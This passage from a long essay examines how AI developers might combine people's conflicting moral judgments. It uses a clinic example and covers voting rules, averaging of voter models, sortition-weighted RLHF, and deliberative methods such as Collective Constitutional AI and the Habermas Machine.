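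| Woman first | 0.2 | 55% | 25% |
| Husband first | 0 | 45% | 20% |
| Ask her | 1 | – | 55% |

The original survey would have reported a narrow majority for "woman first" and missed an option that most people prefer to either. The three-option figures are uncertain because the formula assumes that a new option takes the same proportion of supporters from each existing one, but "ask her" might appeal mostly to people who had chosen "woman first" to protect her privacy. Letting respondents suggest options before the experiment starts would help the researcher find missing ones, but someone would still have to choose which to include.

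No list of options would correct for preferences that people have adapted to fit a custom. A woman with such a preference may choose "husband first" ten times in a row, and that consistency would make her answers look like the most reliable data in the survey.

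## How should conflicting moral judgments be combined?

Even after a good survey of the clinic's town, the assistant has to turn 1,000 answers into one decision about delivering a test result. In 2020, Seth Baum used the term "social choice ethics" for the idea that a machine should follow the combined moral views of a society. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik agree with him that a designer who takes this approach has to make three moral choices: whose views count (standing), how to record them (measurement), and how to turn them into one decision (aggregation). Each choice can change the outcome at the clinic.

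Approval of the husband-first custom is 45% if every resident counts, 30% if only women count and 60% if only men count. One can defend counting everyone, because everyone lives with the custom, or counting only women, because the results in question are theirs. Few people would openly defend counting only men, but a builder who relies on local texts comes close to doing that, because men write 85% of them.

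The ballot's options affect the result. This ballot recorded only whether residents approved of the custom, so it did not separate those who object from those who have no opinion. If 150 of the 550 residents who did not approve have no opinion, supporters outnumber opponents by 450 to 400. A ballot with a "no opinion" box would then have shown a majority for the custom among residents who had a view.

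To see the effect of the aggregation rule, suppose the residents rank three options: telling the husband first, telling the woman first, and asking her in private whom to tell.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | Husband first | Ask her | Woman first |
| 300 | Woman first | Ask her | Husband first |
| 250 | Ask her | Woman first | Husband first |

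Three commonly used voting rules give three different answers from the same ballots. If the option with the most first choices wins, the assistant tells the husband. In a run-off between the two most popular options, "ask her" drops out, its 250 supporters move to "woman first", and that option wins by 550 to 450. Under a Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, "ask her" wins with 1,250 points, against 900 for "husband first" and 850 for "woman first".

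### A model of every voter

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that combines people's views in advance, so that a self-driving car can use them in an emergency. It works in four steps:

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. Each outcome is a list of 23 numbers, which record how many characters of each kind would die, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
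2. For each voter *i*, the program fits a list of weights, **β**ᵢ. The voter's score for an outcome **x** is **β**ᵢ · **x** plus some random variation, so the probability of choosing **x** over **z** is Φ(**β**ᵢ · (**x** − **z**)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. The program averages the weights of all *N* voters: **β̄** = (1/*N*) Σ **β**ᵢ.
4. In an emergency, the car picks the available outcome with the highest value of **β̄** · **x**.

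The car would use the vote only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to do.

The researchers fitted the system to 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website and tested it on 3,000 dilemmas. The averaged model picked the same outcome as a Borda count based on the individual voters' models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

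These figures measure only how little the averaging step loses, not whether the voter models describe the voters well or whether the chosen outcomes are right. Each visitor made about 14 comparisons on average, very few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten weights, the method found the correct winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many voters. Some of them also worked on a similar system for a Pittsburgh food charity, where the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many of these voters answered as many as 100 questions, and their models predicted about 90% of their choices.

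The paper also proves a theorem about every voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option worse off for gaining support. When applied to the averaged model, every such rule makes the highest-scoring option a winner, possibly tied with others.

This does not remove the conflict between the three rules at the clinic, because the theorem applies only after step 3, when a single list of weights has replaced the three groups of residents who ranked the options differently. By deciding to average, the designer has already chosen how to resolve the groups' disagreement, so the voting rule in step 4 has nothing left to settle.

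Noothigattu and colleagues defend combining views by citing a 2017 paper by Vincent Conitzer and co-authors, who suggest that a combined system could be morally better than any one person because individual mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate". This is plausible for mistakes that vary from person to person, but it does not apply to a bias that many voters share, such as the interest the town's men have in a custom that favours them.

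### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined the averaging step using a simplified population of two groups. Everyone in a group has the same weights, represented as an arrow of length 1. The angle between the two arrows determines how often the groups disagree. At 90°, they disagree on half of all possible pairs of outcomes, and at 180°, they disagree on all of them.

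Let α be the minority's share of the population and θ the angle between the groups. The average arrow lies at an angle φ from the majority's, where

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

The minority gets its way in a fraction φ/θ of the disputed cases. Suppose the clinic counts only women, so that supporters of the custom are a minority of 30%, and that the two sides differ over many decisions about medical news. If everyone answers truthfully, the formula gives these results:

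| Angle between the groups | Share of cases in dispute | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

When judgments are averaged, a minority of 30% always wins less than 30% of the disputes, and its share of wins shrinks as the groups disagree more. A minority therefore has the least influence where norms are most contested.

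The result depends on every arrow having the same length. The weights that Noothigattu's program fits have no fixed length, so a minority with large weights can outweigh the majority, as in the previous section's example of moral uncertainty. Averaging can therefore give a minority too little influence or too much.

Feffer and colleagues then let people misreport their weights to get a better result. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that moves the average exactly onto its own true weights. A minority of 30%, for example, can pull the average by up to arcsin(0.3/0.7), or about 25°, and the majority can cancel this by exaggerating by 25° in the opposite direction. If the outcome is stable, meaning that neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. When the groups are more than about 155° apart, no stable outcome exists.

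This analysis assumes that people know the sizes of the groups and can report weights directly. A visitor to the Moral Machine would have struggled to carry out such a strategy, but an organised group in a small town might manage a rough version. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members would not have to coordinate, because each would benefit from the same exaggeration.

Other rules prevent this manipulation but have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes the reason to exaggerate in this two-group model, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is truthful. Under random dictatorship, the system picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and a minority of 30% wins 30% of disputes on average. But if the clinic drew a resident for each test result, two women with the same wishes could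 receive different treatment by chance.

### Does voting avoid the moral question?

These systems are appealing because the designer doesn't need to know which moral theory is true. Baum and Slavkovik reply that social aggregation "merely relocates" moral reasoning, often to a place where it is harder to inspect.

Combining people's views is different from combining the moral considerations that bear on an option. In one example, a moderator must decide whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph. Censoring it has one point in its favour, protecting a naked child's dignity, and one against it, suppressing a historical document. Leaving it online has two points in its favour, its historical value and its place in the public domain, and one against it. A moderator that requires at least two favourable points may leave the picture online but may not censor it. If a single unfavourable point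 rules an option out, neither option is permissible. The considerations are the same under both rules, so someone has to decide how to combine them.

A designer who surveys the public still has to combine conflicting judgments. Each voter weighs dignity against history in her own way, and the survey records only her conclusion. Baum and Slavkovik add that no voting rule has every property one might want, so choosing a rule means choosing which properties to give up.

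*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) takes the opposing view. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. Developers already combine conflicting feedback whenever they train a model on many people's ratings, and the paper argues that they should use a rule whose properties researchers have studied rather than one that a training procedure happens to produce.

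The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Social choice theory can show the clinic that its choice of rule determines the winner and that people can manipulate an average. This is useful even if Baum and Slavkovik are right, because a designer must know she has made a choice before she can defend it. But the theory does not determine which residents should vote, or whether protecting a minority matters more than preventing strategic answers. Baum and Slavkovik's criticism is strongest against a developer who presents the result of a vote as morally neutral.

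### Choosing a jury or keeping the split

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes designers choose explicitly whose judgments count. The model learns to predict how each annotator would label a case, instead of learning one answer per case. A designer then specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict.

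If 60% of men and 30% of women in the clinic's town approve of the custom, a jury of six men and six women from the town would average 45% approval. A jury of twelve women would average 30%, and one of eight men and four women would average 50%. A designer could therefore change the verdict by seating a few more men. The jury method's advantage over Delphi is that users and critics can see who is on the jury and object to its make-up. But it relies on predictions of what people would say, and those predictions may be poor for groups with few annotators.

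Another option is to keep the different views separate. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest replacing their single average with a few models, each representing a different outlook. They leave open how to choose an action when those models disagree. An assistant that only gives information may not have to choose, since it can report that 60% of men and 30% of women approve of the custom, but an assistant that has to deliver a test result must still decide how to act.

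### Choosing raters by lottery

Developers can also try to correct the pool of people who supply the feedback. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) adapts sortition, the selection of citizens' assembly members by lottery. It uses the PRISM dataset, which includes its raters' demographic details.

Their program first looks for panels of 145 raters that roughly match adults in the United States on seven characteristics: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. It then sets up a lottery among these panels that makes the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. The researchers used the lottery in two ways:

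- For the Hard Panel, they drew one panel and trained a model only on its members' preferences.
- For the Soft Panel, they kept everyone's preferences but weighted each rater by the chance of being selected. A rater with a 30% chance counts three times as much as one with a 10% chance.

In both versions, a rater who made many comparisons gets no extra weight for doing so.

The researchers trained versions of Llama, Meta's open model, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They tested the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers by how well they followed it. The table shows the ranking for the largest models. "US subset" is a group that PRISM's creators had already marked as representative of the United States.

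| Rank | Training data | Raters | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 |
| 2 | US subset | 230 | 9,541 |
| 3 | Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| 4 | Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 |

The Hard Panel model beat the unweighted model in 61.8% of comparisons, and the Soft Panel model beat it in 52.0%. The advantages grew with model size.

Sana and colleagues attribute the gains to better representation, but their results only partly support this. The Soft Panel's training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery might draw. If representation were the main cause, the Soft Panel should have done about as well as a typical Hard Panel, yet its advantage was tiny. The two best models also had the smallest datasets, and all the models trained for the same number of steps, so these two trained on each preference many more times. To check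 whether this mattered, the researchers shortened the training of both, and the ranking held, though the gaps shrank slightly. But they drew only one Hard Panel for the main test, so a lucky draw of members may also have helped it.

The panel is also limited as a sample of Americans. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, because the researchers chose people who matched American demographics wherever they lived. A Christian nurse in Manchester may have different views from one in Ohio. Another language model judged the answers, so the test does not show whether Americans would have preferred the Hard Panel model.

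In the clinic's town, a lottery could correct the overrepresentation of men in the texts and bring measured approval down from 55.5% to about 45%, but only after someone had decided that all residents should count equally. Quotas for separate characteristics can also miss the people most affected. A panel could include the right number of women and the right number of married people but hardly any married women.

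### The voting rule inside ordinary training

Developers who combine people's moral judgments are using a voting rule, even if they never think about voting rules. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) identifies the rule implicit in standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers pool everyone's ratings without recording who gave them.

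They measure how much a person benefits from a model by comparing it with one that picks between two answers by tossing a coin. If *u* is how strongly the person prefers answer A to answer B, and *p* is the probability that the model gives A, the benefit from that question is

*u* × (*p* − ½)

The total benefit is the average over all the questions the model receives. The researchers assume that *u* is a weighted sum of measurable features of the answers, and that people ask the finished model the same mix of questions that the raters saw. Under these assumptions, pooled training has the same average effect on each person as a lottery that picks one of each question's raters at random and gives the answer that rater would choose.

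Suppose 85% of the raters for the clinic's assistant are men, as in the earlier example about annotators. Then 55.5% of all the raters approve of telling the husband first, so the trained assistant would do so in 55.5% of cases. By hiring these raters, the developer has decided whose judgments count, perhaps without noticing. Models that exaggerate the majority view in their training data, as some of Liu and colleagues' did, would leave the minority worse off than the lottery would.

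Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe rules under which nobody gains by misreporting. One family of rules takes a separate vote on each question and counts only which answer people prefer, not how strongly, so exaggerating has no effect. But ignoring strength can lower the total benefit when a few people care a great deal and everyone else slightly prefers the opposite answer. They prove that, for this reason, random dictatorship achieves almost none of the possible total benefit in the worst case. That extreme pattern did not appear in their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, the Moral Machine and ratings of chatbot answers.

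One proposed remedy for people who lose badly is a harm floor. The designer sets a minimum benefit for every person, then chooses the model with the highest total benefit among those that meet this minimum. Mathematically, this amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. Maximising total benefit without a floor left some of the 2,387 people who had rated chatbot answers worse off than a coin toss would have, as did pooled training and random dictatorship. With a floor, nobody fell below it, but the average benefit dropped as the floor rose. Most of this drop came from protecting a small number of people.

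A floor works best when people can lose on one question and gain on another. Suppose the husband-first custom were the only question. Its supporters would lose if the assistant told the woman first more than half the time, and its opponents would lose if the assistant did so less than half the time. A floor of zero for everybody would therefore force the assistant to toss a coin.

The floor also protects people's preferences, whatever they are about. The respondents in the kidney data were choosing between other people, so "harm" there means that the system's decisions went against their opinions, not that they missed a transplant. At the clinic, a neighbour's annoyance that a wife heard her own result would count in the same way as the wife's loss of privacy, and would count for more if he felt more strongly than she did. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives power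 to whoever sets the weights and floors, but do not address who that should be.

### When should a majority not decide?

Suppose the clinic holds two ballots, one on opening later on Thursdays and one on telling husbands first, and both end 60% to 40%. A majority seems entitled to settle the opening hours, because the clinic can have only one set of hours, the losers give up little, and they may win next time.

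The second ballot differs in all these respects. The clinic can treat each patient according to her own wishes, so the town doesn't need a common answer. The burden falls on the same group every time, and many of those voting for the custom will never bear it. These are good reasons not to let a majority decide, even a majority of 90%.

A rule based only on the votes cannot distinguish these two ballots, because the numbers are identical. The properties that make a voting rule seem fair also prevent it from treating the ballots differently. Noothigattu's theorem covers rules that are anonymous, meaning that they treat all voters alike, so they cannot give a patient more say over her own result than her neighbours have. These rules are also neutral, meaning that they treat all options alike, so they cannot give "the patient hears first" any special protection.

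A designer could also record whom each decision affects, how strongly people feel, and how opinion differs between groups. If 60% of men but 30% of women endorse a judgment, the gap is a useful warning, and a system could send such questions to a person instead of settling them by vote. But someone has to decide how large a gap should trigger the warning, and the gap alone doesn't show which side has the better claim.

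She could also ask residents whether the majority *should* decide who hears a woman's result. They might widely agree that it should not, even if they like the custom. If they disagreed, the clinic would need a rule for combining those answers too. A majority that wanted to control other people's medical news could vote that it was entitled to, and counting the votes would not show whether it was right.

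## Does deliberation produce better moral data than polling?

In the clinic example so far, residents cast all the ballots before anyone had given them a reason to change their minds. In deliberation, people learn about the question and exchange reasons with others who see it differently. Supporters claim this produces better moral data because people can defend the resulting judgments and those who disagree have had a chance to contest them.

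Reasons matter because people can vote the same way for different reasons. Suppose two men in the clinic's town approve of the husband-first custom. One wants to break bad news to his wife gently, and might be satisfied if a nurse did it. The other thinks a wife should have no secrets from her husband, so only the custom will satisfy him. A ballot would record their votes as identical. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of any system that stores only preferences. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings alone make the dispute look like a difference in taste, although each side has arguments that the other could examine.

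*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how public discussion changed the American system for allocating kidneys. In the early 2000s, the system considered patients' time on the waiting list and the years of life they could expect to gain. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it ignored medical urgency. Over 20 years, many rounds of public consultation led to a new algorithm that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups praised the new algorithm.

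The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma: a public process can rarely combine wide participation, equal influence and careful discussion. A national vote includes many people without careful discussion, while a citizens' assembly brings only a few dozen or a few hundred people together to discuss an issue. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports that research on citizens' assemblies has found opinions sometimes converge and sometimes polarise, and decisions can get better or worse. A developer therefore needs to know who took part in a deliberation, and how, before treating its results as better than a poll's.

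### From a discussion to training data

A developer can turn the outcome of a deliberation into principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses such principles to choose the better of two answers for preference training. The outcome can also be a statement that a group has endorsed, stored with each member's ranking of it and the alternatives. A developer can use those rankings to train a model that predicts which statements people will accept. Participants can also judge which of several values is the wisest guide in a particular situation, which gives the developer a ranking of values instead of answers.

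### A constitution written by public vote

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues trained what they believe was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, excluding people who had never heard of generative AI. On Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's, the participants contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes.

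The researchers wanted principles that people with different outlooks could accept. A program sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, then gave each statement *s* a score called group-aware consensus:

GAC(*s*) = *P*(agree | group A) × *P*(agree | group B)

The score is high only if both groups agree, which stops a large group from outvoting a small one. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in each group.

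Few positions on a contested norm could meet that threshold. Suppose the two opinion groups in the clinic's town were its men and its women. The husband-first custom would score 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. Even if everyone who does not approve of the custom supported telling the woman first, that rule would score only 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28. The town's constitution would include neither, and the assistant would have to settle the dispute using its other principles or whatever it learned in pretraining.

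Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

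The public's model was also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give political opinions, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People's political opinions are therefore a poor guide to what they want a machine to say about politics. A poll can also reveal this difference if it asks how the machine should behave.

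The experiment did not measure whether the models followed particular principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for constitutional AI. The experiment also left the models to resolve conflicts between principles.

Organisers influence such a process by choosing what people discuss. Huang's team supplied 21 example statements and removed others that they judged to be duplicates, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. They reply that the examples probably made little difference among so many statements. That is plausible, but it does not address the removals. For instance, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because training on a constitution could not give a model that ability. The reason is sound, but the statement still expressed a view about what the company should build.

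Participants could vote on each other's statements but could not reply to them directly. Nobody had to defend a view, and someone who voted "disagree" could explain why only by writing a new statement. The results are evidence that public input can change a model, but they provide little evidence about the value of exchanging reasons.

### A machine that drafts the group's view

The 2024 paper by Tessler and colleagues describes the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to find common ground in small groups. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In the experiments, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

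1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion in private.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select a few.
4. The participants rank these drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and the participants vote again.

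In 75 groups, the researchers also asked one member to act as mediator, with a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but did not find them significantly better at summarising the opinions fairly or at including the minority's view. The comparison covered only first drafts, because the human mediators received no criticisms to work from.

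The second round is better evidence that contesting a statement improves it. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revisions ignored the criticisms. People still ranked the revisions that used the criticisms above those that ignored them.

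Groups were also less divided afterwards. Because people change their answers to close questions even without a discussion, this shift means little without a comparison. The researchers therefore had members of other groups read one another's opinions directly, with no mediator, and those groups did not converge. The mediated groups did, although their members saw only a machine's attempts to combine their opinions, never each other's. This fits poorly with the claim that exchanging reasons is what improves judgments.

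Moving closer together is not always an improvement, either. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a criticism by Volpe (2025), who points out that Habermas did not want people to organise discussion around reaching a consensus. A system that searches for the most widely acceptable statement may also find one that avoids the dispute. Everyone in the clinic's town could endorse "Families should handle medical news with care", but the assistant could not use it to decide whom to call.

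According to the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues, the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority more than its share of weight. But support for the majority's position grew during deliberation. A developer who trained a model on the revised statements would therefore give minority opinions more weight than one who trained it on the members' final opinions.

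The Habermas Machine also does not provide the information that is supposed to distinguish a deliberated judgment from a first reaction. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that it looks for common ground among people who are already informed, and that informing them would require a separate system. Using AI may also affect who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, particularly those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would facilitate. If the sceptics stay away, a process meant to set rules for AI will under-represent them.

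### Who speaks in a live discussion?

For *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues held discussions with 44 people from four groups that have been marginalised in the United States: women, Latino Americans, African Americans and Southeast Asian Americans. Each group had two 90-minute online sessions of four to six people. Beforehand, participants read chatbot conversations that might offend their community, rated how appropriate they were, and gave reasons. They then discussed the conversations with a professional moderator. The researchers turned the discussions into rules for chatbots and asked experts on each community to review the rules.

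Using small, separate groups addresses an old objection to deliberation. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political theorist Lynn Sanders cited research on American juries, in which white, male and better-educated jurors tended to talk more and to lead the group. Iris Marion Young argued in *Communication and the Other* (1996) that the usual standards of debate favour people who speak calmly and formally, and that greetings, rhetoric and personal stories should count as well. If they are right, a dataset built from discussions can present the opinions of the most confident speakers as everyone's considered judgment.

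Besides separating the communities, Bergman and colleagues paid participants and let them use two letters in place of their names. These measures probably made it easier to talk about racist or sexist remarks. Some differences in status remained, since each session deliberately mixed people of different ages and incomes, who could see one another on video. The Habermas Machine goes further by having everyone write in private, so nobody can interrupt or dominate. But private writing favours people who write well, and participants cannot question one another.

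Separate groups create a different risk. *The Law of Group Polarization*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that people who already lean the same way usually hold a more extreme version of their view after talking, because they hear mostly arguments for one side and want the others to think well of them. Sunstein accepted that such groups can also help people of low status develop views they would keep quiet about in mixed company. Separating people to protect the quieter ones therefore creates the conditions in which polarisation is most likely.

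Suppose the clinic holds a women-only meeting, and 90% of the women speak against the husband-first custom at the end. They may have pushed one another towards an extreme, or those who already disliked the custom may have discovered how many others did, as the Saudi husbands discovered that their neighbours supported women working. Anonymous ballots before and after the meeting would help the clinic tell which happened. If 70% disapprove in both ballots, the meeting did not change the women's opinions, but it changed what they were willing to say in public or put pressure on the rest to join in. If disapproval rises from 70% to 90% between the ballots, the discussion changed minds, and the clinic would need to look at the arguments to judge whether it changed them for good reasons.

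*STELA* cannot show whether discussion produced better rules than a survey would have. Bergman and colleagues compared the participants' rules with those of AI developers, but the two groups differed in background as well as in whether they had discussed the matter.

### Reasons without a discussion

Some projects collect people's reasons without bringing the people together. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman introduced one such method, moral graph elicitation, in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). A chatbot asks each participant how an AI system should respond to a difficult request and why, until it can describe the value behind the answer. Participants then read about someone who moved from one value to another in the same situation and judge whether that person became wiser. These judgments are combined into arrows from less wise values to wiser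 ones, which form the moral graph. A model can then follow the value that ranks highest for the kind of situation it faces.

Klingefjord and his co-authors tested the method with 500 Americans and three divisive requests, including one for advice about an abortion. About 89% of the participants considered the final graph fair, even if others had not judged their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked near the top, although those people had no extra votes.

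That is a promising result for contested norms, since a majority vote gives no special weight to the people a norm burdens. But it depends on the other participants being willing to recognise those people's experience. In a town where most men think a wife's medical news belongs to her husband, participants might judge that a woman who gave up her claim to privacy had become wiser, and the graph would record her change as moral progress.

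*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, January 2026) used written reasons to build a constitution, because a choice between two answers is compatible with many principles. For example, a user told a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and an annotator preferred the longer of two polite requests for clarification. A program that saw only this choice might infer that people like detail, but the annotator had written that the other answer sounded dismissive.

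Their method has a language model rewrite such reasons as principles, group similar ones, summarise each group and keep the summaries that best predict people's choices. It also adds principles from the instructions people wrote for the PRISM dataset. The researchers compared the resulting ten principles with ten that an older method inferred from choices alone. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 40 preferred the new one for governing AI in the United States.

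The preference probably comes more from the added instructions than from the reasons. People who liked the new list often mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, which came up much more often in PRISM than in the annotators' reasons. Fairness, for instance, appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM instructions and 0.7% of the reasons. Another 50 people, who judged principles one at a time without knowing which list they came from, did not prefer the new ones and rated them slightly lower on fairness.

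Bell and colleagues present the list only as a proposal that the people affected should discuss and ratify, because nobody whose words went into it had seen the finished principles. The table compares how much contact participants in these projects had with one another.

| Project | Whose views it used | Contact between participants | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | Voted on one another's statements | Principles |
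| Habermas Machine | 5,734 UK residents | Criticised a machine's summary of the group's views | Statements with rankings |
| *STELA* | 44 members of four US groups | Talked to one another | Rules |
| Moral graph elicitation | 500 Americans | Judged one another's values | Ranked values |
| *Beyond Preferences* | People who had written reasons or instructions for existing datasets | None | Principles |

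Only *STELA* relied on live discussion, and it was by far the smallest of the five projects. None of them ran the direct test, which would be to train one model on judgments people made before a discussion and another on judgments the same people made afterwards.

### Common ground during a war

Most of these tests also avoided serious conflict. Tessler's team screened their questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments, and Huang's participants mostly agreed. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) report a much harder case in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. From April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, they ran online dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations.

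About 100 people took part in the first phase and about 120 in the second. They all chose to take part and already worked for peace, so their answers do not represent Israelis or Palestinians in general, a limitation that Konya and colleagues emphasise.

The organisers recognised three sides: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, whom a simple division into Israelis and Palestinians might have marginalised. Each side first held a dialogue of its own. Israeli Jews went first, because whoever did so would have no encouraging results from the others to rely on, and the organisers thought that the more powerful side should take that step. A joint dialogue followed, in Hebrew, Arabic and English. Each dialogue had four steps:

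1. Participants answered questions anonymously and voted on one another's answers.
2. A program estimated the votes that people had not cast and picked out answers with support across different groups.
3. A language model condensed these answers into short statements, which native speakers and representatives of each side checked.
4. All participants voted on the final statements, and the organisers counted only votes that people had actually cast.

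The main measure of agreement was the lowest level of support on any side. If *a*(*s*, *G*) is the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*, then

max–min agreement = the smallest *a*(*s*, *G*) among the groups

Max–min agreement does not depend on how many people from each group vote. If men cast 85% of the votes on the husband-first custom, for example, pooled support rises to 55.5%, but max–min agreement stays at 30%, the share of women who support the custom.

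The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement on every side. All sides ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. It also produced five messages to people in the region. The lowest agreement on any message was 84%, for a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements.

These figures are impressive given that many people had doubted a joint dialogue could work. They are weaker evidence that the process created the agreement, because there was no comparison group and people who had spent years working for peace may have wanted a ceasefire from the beginning. The organisers also published only a selection of the results, chosen partly to avoid giving anyone material to inflame the conflict. This was responsible, but readers cannot see where the participants disagreed. Konya works for Remesh, the company whose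 platform the project used.

The clearest example of what reasons can add came from a live conversation. Participants mostly voted on one another's written answers, as Huang's had, but between dialogues a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders met to discuss the results. Israeli Jewish participants had said they would not accept anyone justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. Some members of the group worried that this would also prevent people from discussing why the attack had happened. They distinguished justifying the attack, which means claiming that it was morally right, from explaining what caused it. Justifying it would remain unacceptable, but explaining it would be allowed. A poll that asked whether people should be able to "justify or explain" the attack would have recorded two opposed camps and missed a rule both could accept.

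### Fear, power and the views that drop out

Konya's team let everyone take part anonymously so that they could be honest without risking their safety. But anonymity does not help people who stay away because they fear surveillance or lack reliable internet access. The researchers suggest choosing a representative sample for the final vote and reaching people by telephone or in person, including in refugee camps.

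The organisers also tried to share control of the agenda. Representatives of each side reviewed the questions, the final statements and the results before the process moved on. This addresses the worry about organisers better than a promise of neutrality would, because either side can object to a loaded question before anybody answers it. But the representatives were peacebuilders or people close to them, so they could not speak for those who rejected the exercise.

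Konya and colleagues acknowledge that searching for agreement favours bland statements, which win support from all sides more easily than specific ones. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, warn that selecting statements by consensus can erase minority views altogether. One alternative is to require justified representation. If organisers select *k* statements from a discussion among *n* people, every group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve of the same statement must include at least one person who approves of a selected statement.

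With 1,000 residents and five statements, the clinic would have to consider any such group of 200 or more. The 350 women who do not approve of the custom would qualify if they all supported "A woman should hear her own result first". But the condition would be met if just one of them also approved of a selected statement about nurses speaking clearly. Stronger versions of the condition require each selected statement to represent about the same number of people. Hafid and colleagues compared selection methods on real data from Remesh and found that none was best by every measure. When the selection was small, a method that combined balanced representation with a preference for varied statements gave the best compromise.

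The right method depends on what the data is for. Statements that all sides accept are good candidates for rules for a machine to follow. If the machine has to recognise a dispute and describe it fairly, the statements that did not win agreement are at least as useful, and developers should keep them along with the reasons people gave.

### What laboratories have done with public input

AI companies have mostly treated public input as advice. In 2024, after the experiment with Huang's team, Anthropic added a principle about respecting people with disabilities to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. While writing its much longer 2026 constitution, the company sought comments from outside experts but did not put the document to a public vote.

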